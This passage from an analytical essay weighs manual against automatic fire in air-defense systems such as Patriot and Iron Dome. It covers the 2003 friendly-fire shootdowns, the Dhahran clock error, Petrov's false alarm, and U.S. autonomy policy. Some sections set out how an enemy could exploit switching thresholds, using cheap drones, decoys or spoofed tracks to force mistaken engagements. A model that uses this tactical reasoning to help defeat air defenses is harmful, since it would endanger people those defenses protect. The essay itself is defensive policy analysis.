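| 80% | 8.2 | 1.2 |

More training for the crew would do little about this. If the crew in the last row caught every false track it had a chance of catching, the rate would fall only from 8.2 to 8.0. If the crew got a second source of information that cut the shared errors from 80 percent to 40 percent, the rate would fall to 4.6.

Industrial regulators are strict about this kind of dependence. Chambers writes that HSE gives an operator no credit as a separate layer if the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm display, or has other demands on their time. INERIS requires both the person and the equipment they use to be independent of the cause of the accident. A Patriot crew judging a track from Patriot's own radar wouldn't meet either standard. In a large raid, the crew would also have other demands on its time.

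After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army began teaching Patriot trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track, according to Hawley. Querying helps if the computer has measured an aircraft's speed and altitude correctly but given it the wrong label, but it helps much less if interference has created the track, because the answers come from the same radar.

The 80 percent figure is invented, and the real share depends on the fault. Few of the false missile tracks in 2003 led to a shot, but in both shootdowns the check that should have exposed the error also failed. The Tornado didn't answer the radio query, and a second battery reported a missile where White's F/A-18 was flying. A crew can catch most ordinary false tracks and still offer little protection against the few that pass every available check.

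### The clock error at Dhahran

Some faults affect a system whether it is set to fire manually or automatically. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a U.S. Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have stopped it never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the U.S. Congress, traced the failure to how the computer kept time.

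The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. The computer converted that count into a decimal to predict where a missile would appear next, but it could store only 24 bits, so each conversion lost a little precision. The error grew with the count, from 0.0034 seconds after an hour to about a third of a second after 100 hours.

After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the system processed echoes only from a small area around the object's predicted position, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud. According to GAO, the clock error shifted the gate by 137 m after 20 hours, which was enough for the system to lose the missile. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Its clock was off by about a third of a second, which shifted the gate by about 687 m.

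Switching to manual control would not have stopped the Scud from hitting the barracks, even though a crew would have been right to distrust the software. Without a confirmed track, the computer had no target to fire at in automatic mode or to recommend in semi-automatic mode.

The crew needed to know what the fault was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so doing so every few hours would have prevented the problem in either mode. On February 11, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users didn't run their systems that long. They prepared a correction, and on February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

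### Whether anyone can check that it works

A chemical plant that relies on an operator has to show that they can do the job. Bridges and colleagues call for drill data detailed enough to show statistically that workers can act correctly in the time allowed. An auditor then reviews the program, typically after the first year and then every five years.

An air force or army could do the same for crews. To be 95 percent sure that a crew misses fewer than one false track in ten, testers would have to present 29 false tracks and see the crew catch every one. To show that it misses fewer than one in 100, they would need 299. The crew must not know which tracks are false, so the testers would have to keep inventing new scenarios. They could do this for 29 tracks with a lot of work, but probably not for a few hundred.

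Hawley's 2007 review reports that the Army assumed Patriot operators would compensate for the system's known problems in classifying tracks, but that nobody verified this in testing. Informal disuse is even harder to assess. When crews kept their launchers on standby in 2003, commanders could not have learned from any manual how often somebody would forget what an order to ready them would do. Without that failure rate, nobody can calculate how safe the layers are together.

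Disuse can also keep the people who could fix the automation's faults from finding them. Suppose a fault in the firing logic appears once in 1,000 hours of automatic operation. If 20 batteries each use automatic mode for an hour a week, the fault will take about 50 weeks to appear on average. If they all use it around the clock, it will take about two days. An army that rarely uses automatic mode may therefore not discover the fault until a war begins and it switches the mode on.

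Something similar happened with the clock error. Patriot had no built-in data recorder in 1991, and American commanders decided not to use portable ones because they thought the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and GAO says their data revealed the shifting gate. The Americans' caution may have been reasonable for each battery, but it left them dependent on Israeli recordings to find a fault in their own equipment.

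Semi-automatic mode reveals more of the system's errors than switching the computer off would, because the system still classifies tracks and recommends shots. If crews recorded every recommendation they refused and why, developers could find most classification errors without any automatic launches. This would require working recorders, which the battalion that shot down White did not have.

Open refusal can be informative. In the 1990s, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration spent more than $3.5 billion on an automated air traffic control system. Hawley writes that the project ended because controllers were reluctant to accept the system and tests suggested it might not be reliable enough. The controllers' reluctance was public, was accompanied by test results, and reached people who had the power to cancel the project.

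By contrast, people involved in Patriot's development tended to dismiss human-performance problems as training issues that somebody could fix later, and mostly nobody did, according to the same review. Hawley reported in 2017 that restrictions similar to those that followed the 2003 shootdowns were still in place. An order to avoid automatic mode until developers fix a named fault gives them something to work on, but they can learn very little from a general restriction after 14 years about whether the software has improved.

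### Petrov and the five missiles

The most famous case of a person rightly disbelieving an automated warning took place on September 26, 1983. Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center when a satellite system reported the launch of one American nuclear missile and then four more. He decided the reports were a false alarm.

WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) reports that a handful of missiles seemed strange to Petrov because he had been trained to expect an all-out attack, and that he didn't completely trust the system because it was fairly new. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground-based radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off cloud tops for missile launches. Programmers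 later rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

Petrov's doubt worked so well because he had evidence that didn't come from the satellite. Sunlight on clouds caused the satellite's false alarm, but it could not affect ground radar or his expectations about how the United States would start a nuclear war. His general distrust of a new system was weaker evidence because it would have made him equally skeptical of a real attack.

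He also had time to wait. His job was to report an attack, not to shoot the missiles down, and if they had been real, radar would probably have confirmed them while his superiors could still respond. A ship's crew that waited several minutes to confirm a sea-skimming missile would already have been hit. Most air-defense crews also cannot reason from the number of missiles as he did, because five is a normal size for a conventional attack.

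People disagree about how much depended on Petrov. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis said that Petrov's protocols required him to report the warning up the chain of command. But RFE/RL quotes a 2006 statement by Russia's mission to the United Nations that neither country would consider using nuclear weapons based on a single source, and that ground radar and other systems would have to confirm an attack. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so. If the mission was right, Petrov was one of several safeguards, and his case is a better argument for having separate sensors than for relying on a skeptical operator.

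### Iron Dome and the machine-gun fire

A false launch in Israel appears to support manual control. On the night of March 25, 2018, Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets, misidentified machine-gun fire from a Hamas exercise in Gaza as rockets heading for an Israeli community and fired a salvo of interceptors. Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reports about 20 interceptors, while Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reports 10. At roughly $50,000 per interceptor, the salvo cost between $500,000 and $1 million.

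However, a person seems to have approved the interception. Ahronheim writes that Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defenses, said the battery commander was right to intercept. In Zitun's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, Haimovich says "we had five seconds to decide" and that he didn't care at the time whether the object was a mortar, a rocket or machine-gun fire. With five seconds and only the system's own data, the commander had little chance of catching the error.

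The military had made the system more sensitive because it expected unrest at the Gaza border. Lower sensitivity might have prevented the launch, but it would have increased the risk of missing a real rocket. Haimovich was willing to waste interceptors to avoid that risk, which seems right for a battery with plenty of interceptors and no friendly aircraft in the way.

False launches still do harm beyond wasting interceptors. The sirens sent thousands of people running for shelter, and Gross notes that false alarms can make residents less likely to take the next one seriously. Israeli tanks also shelled two Hamas positions afterward, possibly in the mistaken belief that the gunfire had been aimed at Israel. At a tenser time, such retaliation could start a much larger fight.

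Leaving classification to people can also cause a real threat to be judged harmless. After a Houthi drone hit an apartment building in Tel Aviv, an Israeli air force official said the air force relied on operators to interpret radar data rather than on automatic classification. The system had detected the drone, but it was classified as harmless because of human error, according to Janes' *IAF says human error responsible for lethal UAV attack*.

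### One fault in every battery

Manual approval is most valuable against a fault that many batteries share, because crews in different places make different mistakes at different times. Copies of the same program fail in the same way under the same conditions, so a bad software update could cause one error across a whole country's defenses. So could an intruder who tampers with the software, or an enemy who uses *spoofing*, which means transmitting false signals that the system treats as real.

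Suppose an update makes each of 60 batteries mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile on the same afternoon. In automatic mode, they might fire on all 60 aircraft before anyone understood what was wrong. If each battery's crew had to approve the shot and independently missed one error in ten, they would fire on about six. The delay while crews decided would also help, because the first crew to find the fault could warn the others. But if the update also corrupted the display, so that 80 percent of the errors fooled the crews and they still missed one in ten of the rest, they would fire on about 49.

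Iron Dome is a mild example of an update causing trouble. Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) reports that a battery at Ashkelon fired at gunfire inside Gaza in November 2015, after recent upgrades had made the system highly sensitive. The interceptor exploded in midair once it was clear there was no target. Only one battery fired, but oversensitivity was still a problem in the 2018 salvo. The Jerusalem Post's *Rocket alert sirens sound near Gaza border* reports another launch caused by an "incorrect identification".

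Manual mode is a weaker defense against intruders than against bad updates. If software enforces the rule that a person must approve each shot, an intruder who controls that software may be able to fake the approval. Physically disconnecting the launchers would stop the intruder, but the crew could not defend anyone until somebody reconnected the launchers.

An enemy able to put false missiles on a crew's screen could also exploit disuse. It might do this every night for a week, hoping the crew would switch to manual and learn to ignore the alarms, and then launch real missiles. Such an enemy would want crews to react as Echo Battery did in 2003, when it refused to fire at 15 tracks. If crews always respond to false tracks by giving up automatic fire, the enemy can partly disable the defense without breaking into its computers.

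### Faults, tempo and separate information

How much protection disuse provides depends on the fault, how fast threats arrive, and whether the crew has information the fault hasn't affected.

| Fault | Few threats, time to check | Saturation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Computer mislabels an aircraft but displays its speed and altitude correctly | Good protection if the crew looks at the data | Fewer mistaken shots, mostly because the crew doesn't reach the tracks; more leakers |
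| Interference or spoofing creates a false missile | Good protection only if the crew has a separate source | The same, but the crew seldom has time to consult it |
| Tracking error hides a real missile | None | None |
| Bad update makes many batteries fire on friendly aircraft | Good protection if the display is still accurate | Can prevent a disaster, at a high price in leakers |

A commander whose battery has just received an update could compare the risks for a single day. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the update contains a fault that would make automatic mode fire on five friendly aircraft before anyone stopped it. If losing an aircraft is as bad as letting ten missiles through, the expected loss from the fault is equivalent to letting half a missile through that day. A manual crew that independently catches nine errors in ten would reduce that loss by 0.45 missiles. If the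 crew would make the same mistake in 80 percent of cases and catch nine in ten of the rest, the reduction would be only 0.09.

But manual control does worse in a large raid. In the earlier twelve-missile example, it let through 4.8 more missiles than automatic mode. If manual control adds no losses in smaller attacks, the crew with independent information should stay in manual mode as long as the chance of such a raid that day is below about 9 percent. For the crew that shares most of the computer's errors, the limit is about 2 percent.

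A base far from the fighting could easily meet either limit and run the new software in manual mode until crews had some experience with it. A city that faces a twelve-missile raid about once a week has a 14 percent chance of one on any given day. On these figures, it should use automatic mode from the start, even if its crews can check the tracks independently.

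## Ways to limit automatic fire without giving it up

A city that expects a large raid every week may need automatic fire, but its commander doesn't have to let the computer fire at everything. The system could fire automatically at some tracks while the crew decides on the rest, or it could switch to automatic only when the crew is about to fall behind. Arrangements like these can recover much of what manual control loses. They also have weaknesses, some of which an enemy who knows the rules can exploit.

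### Automatic fire at some tracks only

The simplest limit is to allow automatic fire only at ballistic missiles. Suppose six ballistic missiles and six subsonic cruise missiles arrive together. The system engages the ballistic missiles itself, so two operators who take 20 seconds per decision have enough time to approve shots at all six cruise missiles. A friendly aircraft is safe from automatic fire unless the computer misclassifies it as a ballistic missile.

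Patriot batteries were already using this limit in 2003 when one of them reacted to a false ballistic missile track and killed Lieutenant White. The limit also does not speed up the defense against a raid of cruise missiles and drones.

Commanders can also limit automatic fire by where a track is, how it moves or when it appears.

| Automatic fire only at tracks that are | Who is safer | How the limit fails |
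|---|---|---|
| In a sector facing the enemy | Aircraft that keep to other sectors | Cruise missiles fly around it, or a misaligned radar puts an aircraft inside it |
| Below 30 m over open sea | Most jets in transit | Helicopters and jets landing on a carrier fly that low, and some missiles dive from high up |
| Faster than 1 km/s | Nearly all crewed aircraft | Most cruise missiles and drones are no faster than a jet |
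| Detected within ten minutes of a commander's order | Aircraft that pass later | A second wave arrives after the order has lapsed |

A sector limit can work very well if the commander chooses the right sector. In the earlier raid of twelve missiles and four friendly aircraft, suppose eight missiles and one aircraft are in the automatic sector. The system fires at those eight missiles, and the crew has time to approve shots at the other four early enough to allow a second shot at each. The defense therefore stops as many missiles as it would in full automatic mode. At the same error rates as before (5 percent of friendly tracks in automatic mode and 2 percent under manual control), the expected number of mistaken engagements falls from 0.20 to 0.11.

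But if all twelve missiles come from outside the sector, the crew again approves six and misses six. An enemy who learns where the sector ends can program cruise missiles to fly around it, so the commander would have to move the sector often and tell friendly pilots each time.

### Confirmation by a second sensor

Another option is to fire automatically only when a different kind of sensor also detects the missile. This mainly reduces shots at tracks that don't exist. If interference creates 15 false tracks on a radar and the second sensor wrongly confirms one false track in 50, automatic mode would fire at an average of 0.3 of them instead of all 15.

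The second sensor has to work differently from the first, because the same interference can fool two Patriot radars. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a more varied mix of sources in Ukraine, where the battlefield software Delta combines data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, microphones that detect aircraft, and civilian reports sent through chatbots.

If the radar has mistaken a friendly jet for a cruise missile, a second source can catch the error only if it can tell the two apart, as a camera might. A microphone that picks up the jet's engine just confirms that something is there.

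The rule also lets real missiles through if the second sensor misses them. If it confirms 80 percent of them in time, two or three of the twelve in a typical salvo would go unconfirmed. The system should pass those to the crew, who can handle that many, instead of ignoring them. In fog, or after an attack on the sensors, the system might pass all twelve to the crew.

### A veto period before launch

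The computer could also announce each shot in advance and give the crew a fixed time to stop it. This reduces mistaken engagements without requiring anyone to approve the good shots.

Against a subsonic sea-skimmer, the system could wait 50 seconds, long enough for two operators to check four tracks, and still have time for two shots. If the screen showed twelve missiles and four friendly aircraft, and the computer listed the most aircraft-like tracks first, the crew might check all four aircraft while the system prepared to fire at the missiles. If the order were random, they would check one of the four aircraft on average.

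The main drawback of a veto period is delay. The supersonic sea-skimmer leaves 14.5 seconds before the last useful launch, so an operator couldn't finish even one 20-second check. Waiting also leaves fire-control channels idle. In the earlier example of a ship with two channels, a 20-second veto period would cut the number of missiles engaged from eight to six, as manual approval did. The veto period therefore has to vary with the threat and the equipment, and crews have to know how long they have for each track.

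### Switching at a preset raid size

A crew could work manually in small raids and switch to automatic in large ones. A natural threshold is the number of tracks it can decide on in the time available:

**switch when expected arrivals in one window > operators × (window ÷ time per decision, rounded down)**

Two operators who each take 20 seconds per decision can handle six missiles in a 65-second window, so the threshold for switching to automatic fire is six. Suppose subsonic missiles come over the horizon one every five seconds for three minutes, 36 in all. That is 13 in each window, more than twice what the crew can handle. A crew with no warning would see the seventh missile 30 seconds after the first and know that it should switch.

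The next table shows what happens if the crew switches later. It assumes that each shot has a 70 percent chance of success, that the ship has enough channels and interceptors, and that operators always take the most urgent track they can still finish in time.

| Switch to automatic, after the first missile appears | Missiles never fired on | Missiles with time for only one shot | Expected leakers |
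|---|---|---|---|
| Within 90 s | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| At 120 s | 1 | 5 | 5.2 |
| At 150 s | 3 | 9 | 7.9 |
| Never | 13 | 15 | 18.2 |

The crew can switch to automatic fire a minute late without losing anything, because the system can still fire twice at every waiting missile. The crew could use that minute to put an "engage hold" on each friendly aircraft. Another minute of delay lets nearly five more missiles through, and never switching lets through 15 more than switching in time. With four friendly aircraft present and the usual error rates, never switching would avoid 0.12 mistaken engagements, so manual control would be better only if one mistaken engagement were at least as bad as letting about 125 missiles through.

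The rule fails badly if the tracks are false. A threshold of six would have put Echo Battery into automatic mode in 2003 just as 15 probably false tracks appeared on its screens. The count should therefore include only tracks that a separate source supports, such as a satellite warning of an enemy missile launch.

A single threshold for all threats would also be a mistake, because the same two operators can handle 34 slow drones but no supersonic sea-skimmers. A better rule is to add up the seconds of work the tracks require and switch to automatic fire when the operators can't finish in time. Ten slow drones need 200 seconds of work, and two operators have 700 seconds between them before the drones' deadlines, so they wouldn't need to switch.

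### How an enemy can use the rule

An enemy who knew that a battery counted all tracks equally could force it into automatic mode with seven cheap drones. The best time to do this would be when friendly aircraft were returning, because with 20 of them in range, automatic mode would add an expected 0.6 mistaken engagements. At the prices UNITED24 Media gives, the drones would cost $700,000, and seven Patriot interceptors to shoot them down would cost $35 million.

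Counting seconds of work makes this more expensive, because the enemy would need at least 35 slow drones to overload the crew. Excluding drones from automatic fire would remove the incentive, but somebody else would then have to shoot them down. The enemy could also use decoys that look like missiles on radar, which are harder for the rule to exclude.

An enemy can also get more missiles through by staying just under the threshold for automatic fire. If six subsonic missiles arrive together, the battery stays in manual mode, the last two approvals come too late to allow a second shot, and an average of 0.96 missiles get through. If seven arrive, the battery switches to automatic and an average of 0.63 get through.

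Lowering the threshold to four fixes that problem, since the crew can approve four shots in time for two attempts at each missile. On average, 0.36 missiles would get through from a salvo of four, and 0.45 from a salvo of five under automatic fire. But a lower threshold makes it easier for an enemy to force the battery into automatic mode. A commander could keep the threshold secret and change it daily, although the enemy might still infer it by sending small raids and timing how quickly the battery fires.

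An enemy may try to cause a mistaken engagement. In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, U.S. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a country hosting American forces might restrict their access after a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident. He argued that this increases the risk that adversaries will manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such incidents. If he is right, an enemy may see more value in one downed airliner in an allied country than the loss of the aircraft, and the defender should include the possible loss of bases when estimating the harm from a mistaken engagement.

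### More crews and quicker human decisions

Some measures reduce leakers without any automatic fire. Ukraine spreads firing decisions among mobile fire teams and interceptor-drone crews, each handling only what comes near it. A mistake by one team also does less harm than an error in a system that controls 32 long-range missiles. A machine-gun team, for instance, can't hit an airliner at cruising altitude.

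The weakness of this approach is that people are scarce and can carry only limited weapons. CSIS reports that three to six people typically take part in a strike with a single small drone. If interceptor teams were about as large, keeping 40 teams ready in one region would take 120 to 240 people on every shift.

Russia has also found a way around interceptor drones by using faster, jet-powered drones. According to Livingstone, the number it used rose fivefold in July 2026, and the newer ones outrun most Ukrainian interceptors. Ukraine must stop them with scarce missiles, F-16 fighters and newly installed machine-gun turrets that use AI to aim. The F-16s make automatic ground fire more dangerous, because friendly jets are now chasing fast drones through the same airspace.

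Automated aiming can be useful even when a person still decides whether to fire. The computer tracks the target and calculates how far ahead of it to shoot, so the gunner only has to identify the target. A drone flying at 600 km/h toward a gun with an effective range of 1.5 km reaches the gun nine seconds after coming within range. A gunner aiming by hand might spend most of that time getting on target. Automated aiming reduces misses, but it doesn't help the gunner recognize an F-16 and can make a mistaken shot more likely to hit.

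Operators can also save time by approving fire on a whole formation with one decision. The system would then have to show them any track that differed from the rest, since a friendly fighter chasing the missiles could end up inside the group.

### What American policy allows

American policy makes special provision for automatic fire under saturation attack. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and fire on them with no more human input. Patriot's automatic mode fits that definition even though a crew can override it, but its semi-automatic mode does not, because a person selects the targets. A person who approves a particular formation has also selected the targets, but one who approves a general class, such as every aircraft of one type, has not.

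New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts a weapon from this review if it meets all of these conditions:

- operators can intervene and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur";
- the weapon selects and engages materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- it provides local defense for an installation with people in it, or for a crewed platform such as a ship;
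- its purpose is to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks.

The exemption covers only the senior review. The weapon must still pass a legal review and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must keep its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or stop and ask an operator. Commanders also need specific approval to use a weapon outside the exemption. This requirement could affect a battery that left automatic mode on all day against ordinary aircraft, since it would not be under saturation attack for most of that time.

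The condition about intervention is hardest to meet in the attacks the exemption covers, because supervisors have the least time to notice a bad shot. The definition depends on whether the designers provided a way to intervene, so a system could qualify even if its crew would usually be too slow to use it.

The directive defines reducing the risk of failure as bringing unintended engagements down to an acceptable level while meeting the mission's objectives. It explicitly excludes "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A commander who chose permanent manual control to eliminate automatic mistakes would be applying a different standard.

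The exemption dates from 2012, and the 2023 revision extended it to networked defenses whose weapons are not located at the installation they protect. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* points out that the human supervisor can now be somewhere else too. If the network fails and nobody is on site, the weapon may still fire. This could save lives if the enemy jams the link just before an attack, but people could die if the weapon malfunctions while its supervisor can't see what it is doing.

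The policy is often misunderstood, even by officials who work with such weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorize the engagement. CSIS says he was wrong. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard. A commander who believes the policy forbids automatic fire might avoid using it without weighing the risks.

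The rules may soon change because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised version seems to have become public by early December.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate defense bill that would write the existing review into law, require ways for operators to intervene and take manual control, and create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The database could be especially valuable for air defense, because wars produce too few friendly shootdowns to measure an error rate. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

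A September Pentagon memo from Hegseth told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The November version requires them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo concerns approvals for equipment, not decisions to fire. Still, a similar record of shots that manual crews never got to take would help commanders compare manual and automatic modes, provided they recorded near-fratricides just as carefully.

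### Whether control beforehand is enough

These limits would not satisfy critics of automatic air defense. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examined 28 air-defense systems with automated features. In a summary of the study, Bode (2021) writes that decades of developing, testing and using such systems have gradually diminished meaningful human control over particular uses of force. Part of the concern is that if governments accept a nominal supervisor as sufficient control in air defense, they may accept the same for other weapons. Drone Wars UK (2021), which published the study with Bode and Watts, cites an estimate that 89 countries already operate air-defense systems.

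Hawley supports much of this from experience. He says nobody has clearly defined the American requirement for "positive human control", and that officials are confident it is met even when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console. The criticism also applies to manual control. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each track and approves whatever the computer recommends exercises little judgment, despite taking part in every shot.

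In a U.S. military monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that people can exercise control before the attack. They certify which weapons are fit for use and decide who may activate them and within what limits, and operators are accountable for the missions they authorize. On this view, a commander who allows automatic fire for ten minutes, in one sector, at objects faster than 1 km/s has exercised more control than a tired operator approving his fortieth shot.

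The disagreement is partly about what people must control. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit a British campaign group with making meaningful human control central to the debate. The group wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks. Limits set an hour earlier might meet that requirement if the whole raid counts as one attack, but may not if each interception is a separate attack.

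The reply is most persuasive when the people who set the limits know the conditions of the day. The missile criteria used in 2003 were a form of control set in advance, but they were so broad that the Tornado met them, and they did little to protect its crew. A commander who narrowed the criteria to missiles Iraq was thought to have, and excluded the approach to Ali Al Salem air base, would have been judging the actual danger.

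It also depends on finding faults before the weapon reaches its users. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and that certification should therefore come before the government awards a contract. That would prevent some problems, but tests of an unfinished design can't establish how the system will behave in a raid, so more would be needed later.

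American policy has become slightly less strict about what those tests must establish. The 2012 directive said they would "ensure" that systems worked as intended, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023) calls a softer requirement. The newer wording is more realistic, since no test can guarantee that a weapon will never make a mistake. But somebody has to decide how much confidence is sufficient, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang.

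### What would justify trust

Hawley sets three requirements for using a system like Patriot prudently. Users must accept that the system can be wrong and learn from experience when to trust it. Crews need a high level of expertise, which they build through hands-on practice with "tough cases". Developers must test how people and the automation work together while they can still change the design. He says the Pentagon usually leaves most of this testing until development is nearly complete, when there is seldom time or money to redesign anything.

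Under the first requirement, trust depends on the situation. A crew might reasonably trust the system against ballistic missiles in clear conditions and distrust it against cruise missiles when friendly jets are returning. Before 2003, the Army instead taught crews to trust the system without question. A general restriction after an accident has the same flaw, because it treats every situation as equally doubtful.

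Commanders also need measured error rates. By the same statistics used to test crews, showing that automatic mode fires on fewer than one in 1,000 friendly tracks would take 2,995 independent friendly tracks without a mistaken shot. The battery can collect these data in semi-automatic mode while the computer records what it would have done in automatic mode.

The test conditions matter more than the number of tracks. Suppose the computer would fire on one friendly track in 10,000 on quiet days and one in 50 during a raid, with jamming, decoys and damaged aircraft whose transponders have failed. If 99 percent of the recorded tracks come from quiet days, the average error rate is about one in 3,300, which greatly understates the danger during raids, when automatic mode is meant to be used. Testers should report a separate rate for raids, even if they have to stage the raids with real aircraft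 and simulated missiles.

They should also try to surprise the system and its crew. Hawley reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script. He recommended that armies learn from high-reliability organizations, such as air traffic control centers and nuclear submarines, whose members stay wary even when everything seems to be working. He judged that Patriot units did not meet that standard.

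Crews should practice handling the particular failures of their arrangement. If automatic fire is limited to ballistic missiles, they need to see false ballistic missile tracks. If they switch to automatic fire at a preset raid size, some exercises should include many false tracks appearing at once, and others a real raid that builds slowly. Crews that rely on a second sensor should sometimes lose it without warning. The exercises must include enough real attacks that crews don't learn to refuse every shot.

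A commander could then widen automatic fire in steps. A new battery might begin by firing automatically only at ballistic missiles in one sector, then add cruise missiles once it had a good record of engaging threats and sparing friendly aircraft in realistic raids. After a major software update, it would return to the narrower limits until testers had repeated the relevant measurements.
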